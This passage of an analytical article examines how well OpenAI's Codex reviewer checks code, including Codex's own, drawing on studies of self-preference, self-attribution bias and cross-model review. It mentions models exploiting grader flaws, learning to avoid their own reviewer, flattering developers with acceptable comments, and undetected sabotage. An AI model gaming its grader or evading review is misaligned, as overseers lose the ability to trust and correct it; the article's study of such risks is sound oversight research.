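OpenAI also uses automated checks to train Codex to write code, but Trębacz argues that a grader for this job should differ from the reviewer that developers see. Nobody has to read the grader's comments during training, so the formula no longer needs a term for checking them. With the other figures for an ordinary bug unchanged, the threshold falls from 21% to 14%. OpenAI accepts over-sensitive graders in training because they catch more mistakes.

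A training grader can also receive extra information about the task, which lets it enforce the instructions precisely. The deployed reviewer has to use an incomplete description to infer what the developer wanted, and the developer trusts it less if it enforces a wrong guess.

Using one grader both to train the generator and to review code in deployment could make it worse at each job. A generator that over-optimizes for the grader may learn to write overly cautious or stylized code that frustrates users. It may also learn to exploit flaws the grader misses, which the deployed reviewer would then miss too.

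The separation is only partial, however. The same model writes and reviews code, so training that changes how Codex writes code can also change how it reviews code. Trębacz acknowledges that the model could come to avoid its own reviewer by default. She also sees developers' responses to comments as a possible training signal. If OpenAI trained the reviewer on those responses, the reviewer could learn to make comments that developers accept, whether or not the comments are right.

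### Does it work as well on Codex's own code?

The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex's cloud version wrote entirely. Of these comments, 46% lead the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz concludes that the reviewer is similarly effective on both, which suggests that oversight "is not being meaningfully weakened", but she adds that no clean, direct measurement exists and that differences between the two sets of pull requests may bias the comparison.

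These figures don't support so strong a conclusion, because pull request authors can dismiss a correct comment, as Trębacz nearly did, or accept a wrong one. Accepting a comment also takes little effort, since they can ask Codex to make the change in the same thread. The author of a Codex-written pull request is presumably the person who requested it, who may know the code less well than someone who wrote it by hand. More than 80% of reactions to the reviewer's comments are positive, but reactions can also be mistaken, and they come only from people who chose to react.

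The response rate also doesn't account for bugs that the reviewer missed. Suppose the reviewer makes 40 comments on human-written code and 40 on AI-written code, and 20 in each group identify real bugs. If authors fix those bugs and ignore the other comments, the response rate is 50% for both. But if the human-written code contained 25 bugs and the AI-written code contained 50, the reviewer caught 80% of the bugs in the human-written code and only 40% in the AI-written code. OpenAI's report doesn't give the share of human-written pull requests that the reviewer comments on, so readers can't compare it with the 36% for AI-written ones.

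The two sets of changes may differ in other ways. Developers may give Codex smaller or more routine tasks. Codex also runs tests and fixes failures before it submits its work, which removes many obvious mistakes and leaves a larger share of subtle ones. Unlike Aletheia, which held the size of the mistakes roughly constant while changing the generator, OpenAI's comparison can't separate these effects.

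Another OpenAI experiment gives more direct evidence of a difference. The researchers collected problems that an earlier review model had flagged in OpenAI's codebase and that people had confirmed were real. They then gave GPT-5.1-Codex different amounts of computation and measured how many of these problems it found.

The reviewer found a large share of the serious problems even with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code. More computation mostly improved its calibration and reduced false alarms. But the reviewer found a smaller share of the known problems in Codex-written code than in human-written code, and the share for Codex-written code fell faster as computation decreased.

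This partly supports OpenAI's argument that checking code can take less computation than writing it. A reviewer can reject a change after finding one flaw, while the generator has to find a solution that works. But the advantage is smaller when the reviewer approves a change, because it would have to rule out every serious flaw to be sure.

The set of known problems is also incomplete, because it includes only those that an earlier model found and a person confirmed. Later versions of the reviewer may well miss the same problems that were left out, so the measured recall is probably too high, perhaps especially for code written by a closely related model. The test also can't establish whether any new problems the reviewer reports are real, so people have to check them.

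OpenAI's results are consistent with a reviewer that is only slightly worse on Codex's code, but they don't rule out a much larger drop in performance. Researchers could measure recall by inserting a known number of bugs into Codex's code, although CriticGPT's results suggest that performance on inserted bugs may not carry over to natural ones. The published evidence concerns ordinary mistakes, so it doesn't show how well the reviewer would catch sabotage. Trębacz presents the reviewer as one layer of defense, alongside methods such as monitoring a model's actions and written reasoning.

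### Are models lenient toward their own code?

A model might overlook bugs in its own code because it favors its own work. Or it might judge all code by the same standard but repeat the misunderstanding that caused the bug. Disguising who wrote the code could reduce favoritism, but it wouldn't correct a misunderstanding.

*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, a 2025 study of eight models judging Java and Python functions, found that models showed little favoritism toward their own code. Three judges were too inaccurate to be informative. Of the other five, only GPT-4-turbo overrated its own code more than other models' code. It accepted its own Java functions 41 percentage points more often than they passed their tests, compared with 19 to 35 points for the other seven models' functions. The difference was statistically significant, but the researchers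 classed its size as negligible.

The judges also underrated human-written functions, though the measure exaggerates this because those functions were reference solutions that had all passed their tests. Any mistake a judge made about them therefore counted as underrating. GPT-4-turbo still seems to have been harsher on people's code, since it accepted only 53% of the human-written Java functions, compared with 72% of all correct ones. This matters for OpenAI too, because Trębacz says the reviewer's training should not depend on whether a person or an AI agent wrote the code.

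*Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) tested whether models can recognize their own code without special training. Five models wrote solutions to Python problems. Each model then read solutions one at a time, some its own and some by two of the other models, and answered whether it had written each one. Balanced accuracy was between 49% and 58% for every model on every benchmark. GPT-5 answered no for all 1,668 solutions it read, including its own.

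When the models had to pick their own solution from a pair, most tended to choose the longer or better documented one. Claude Haiku 4.5, which writes fairly long solutions, therefore seemed good at recognizing its own code when the alternative was DeepSeek-V3's shorter code, choosing correctly 84% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 was right only 31% of the time on the same pairing because it tended to pick Claude's longer solutions.

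Barkhordar and Thapa found one clear case of self-preference. They showed Claude Haiku pairs of solutions, one its own and one by DeepSeek-V3, without saying which model wrote each, and asked which was better. Claude chose its own 75% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 chose Claude's 63% and 64% of the time. When the researchers removed the comments, documentation and type annotations and replaced local names with generic ones, Claude chose its own solution only 48% of the time, about as often as the other judges chose it. Claude seems to have preferred its own solutions mostly because they were well documented.

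A trained classifier could still identify the author of most of the cleaned-up pairs, so the code contains information about who wrote it. Untrained models didn't seem to use that information, but further training could teach them to. The core models' solutions to the simplest benchmark were also much shorter than a typical program under review, averaging only 7 to 20 lines. GPT-5 was the only flagship model among the five.

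The conversation in which a model reviews its own code may matter more than how well it can recognize its own style. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues had models write patches for SWE-bench issues and rate how correct the patches were.

| How the model rated its own patch | AUROC |
|---|---|
| In a new conversation, with the patch in the user's message | 0.99 |
| In a later turn of the conversation containing the patch | 0.92 |
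| In the same response as the patch | 0.89 |

The loss came mostly from higher ratings for wrong patches. When models rated other models' patches in the two formats that made the patch look like their own work, AUROC stayed at 0.99. A developer who tested a reviewer only on other models' code could miss the problem. In a related test on insecure patches, telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code made little difference, so the effect seems to depend on the code appearing in the model's earlier output.

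The 0.99 is surprisingly high, given that SWE-RM, a grader trained for this kind of task, reached only 0.78 on Qwen3-Coder-Flash's attempts at SWE-bench Verified. The correct and wrong patches in Khullar's test were probably much easier to tell apart, so the size of the effect may differ in ordinary review. A developer can easily remedy the effect by starting a new conversation for the review. A model that reviews a finished pull request may already work under similar conditions, while one asked to check its work halfway through a task may not.

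### Would a different model catch more?

Starting a new conversation doesn't give a model new knowledge. If Codex misunderstands how a library works when it writes code, it may have the same misunderstanding when it reviews that code. A model from another company might understand the library correctly, although it could also be a weaker reviewer.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviews by the model that wrote the work with reviews by other models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten code modules, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean, and inserted five errors into each. Claude then reviewed them in the original conversation or a new one. GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models also reviewed them.

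Claude had an F1 score of 27.1% in the original conversation and 28.6% in a new one. GPT-5.4 scored 32.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, scored 24.0%. None of the other scores differed significantly from Claude's score in a new conversation. On the ten code modules, Claude scored 40.7% in a new conversation and GPT-5.4 scored 37.2%, but ten modules are far too few to show that either is better at reviewing Claude's code.

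Together, one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review found 56.7% of the inserted errors, while two Claude reviews in new conversations found 42.7%. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52.4% on the 29 items with usable results, and the mixed pair's lead over them wasn't statistically significant. GPT-5.4 may therefore have helped because it was a better reviewer, rather than because its mistakes were different from Claude's.

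This is weak evidence about models' leniency toward their own code, partly because Claude inserted the errors on purpose. A program matched the reviewers' comments to the errors, and Song didn't check its accuracy by hand. The program could count a comment as correct just for pointing at the right line, and it may have missed matches in reviews written in English because the error descriptions were in Korean. Song also couldn't check the recorded Claude reviews against the model's original output.

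Models from different companies also share many mistakes. Song cites research on more than 350 models. On one set of benchmarks, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A second model can find additional bugs, but its approval isn't fully independent of the first model's.

### AI review in open-source projects

Independent evidence is less favorable to AI reviewers than OpenAI's report. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, dating from 2022 to November 2025. It checked whether the code changed in response to a comment and whether the change remained in the merged version.

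| Reviewer and code | Conversations | Ended with a related change after the first reviewer's comments |
|---|---|---|
| Person reviewing human-written code | 116,874 | 47.6% |
| Person reviewing AI-written code | 6,519 | 17.5% |
| AI agent reviewing human-written code | 154,469 | 24.5% |
| AI agent reviewing AI-written code | 928 | 30.9% |

In the second row, two-thirds of the conversations that began with a person's comment on AI-written code continued with a reply from the agent, and the 17.5% excludes any change that followed. The figure therefore doesn't mean that people's comments were mostly ignored.

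In 94% of the conversations in the last row, an agent reviewed its own code. Its comments led to changes somewhat more often than comments on human-written code, the opposite of OpenAI's result. But the sample is small, and an agent that wrote the code might simply apply its own comments.

Developers adopted 16.6% of the 88,011 specific code suggestions made by AI agents and 56.5% of the 25,673 made by human reviewers. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 rejected AI suggestions that someone had replied to. They found that 28.7% were wrong and 16.4% were unnecessary. In another 24.0%, the developer fixed the code in a different way, so a rejected suggestion can still have pointed to a real problem.

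OpenAI's response rates of 46% and 53% are well above the agents' 24.5% and 30.9%. The Codex reviewer may be better than the others, especially since OpenAI trained it to avoid unimportant comments. But Zhong and colleagues required changes to survive in the merged code, and OpenAI may have counted responses more generously. Codex wasn't among the seven products the study examined individually.

People and AI agents also made different kinds of comments. More than 95% of the agents' comments suggested improvements or reported defects. When people reviewed human-written code, 31% of their comments were attempts to understand the change, such as asking why the author had removed something. Such a question can reveal that the author misunderstood what the software should do, even when the code does what the description says.

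### What a clean review means

Developers may assume that a change is safe if the reviewer makes no comments. In the talk, Trębacz says that people are already starting to rely on the reviewer this way. About 64% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex receive no comment. Authors' responses to comments can't be used to estimate how many of these contain serious bugs.

OpenAI's preference for precision also makes a clean review less informative, because the reviewer may have found a possible problem but not been confident enough to report it. Developers working on a payment system or a security-critical package might want to see these less certain findings, which OpenAI lets them request through the package's instructions.

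Overreliance on the automated reviewer can cancel much of its benefit. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pull requests contain a serious bug. A person reviewing alone catches 40, so 60 get through. The automated reviewer catches 50. If the two miss bugs independently, only 30 get through when both review every pull request. But if the person stops checking pull requests that the automated reviewer passes, 50 get through. This is still better than no automated reviewer, but it loses two-thirds of the possible improvement.

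OpenAI monitors the problem by checking how often merged changes later need bug fixes. Trębacz says such cases have become less common, but the report gives no figures. The reviewer may not be the cause, since the models that write code have also improved. The measure also misses bugs that nobody has found yet.

OpenAI advises developers to use Codex as an additional reviewer, not as a replacement for human review. People don't seem to skip review of AI-written code more often than human-written code, at least in open-source projects. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agents' pull requests with no review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for human-written ones. These figures don't measure how carefully anyone read the code, and a reviewer who sees that Codex had no comments may look only briefly.

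Developers could measure the risk more directly by having engineers thoroughly review a random sample of pull requests that Codex passed without comment. If the engineers found serious bugs in 6 of 200, the estimated rate among clean reviews would be 3%. This would still miss any bugs the engineers overlooked, but it would cover pull requests where Codex left no comments for the author to respond to. Sampling Codex-written and human-written changes separately would also show whether a clean review is less reliable when the same model wrote the code.
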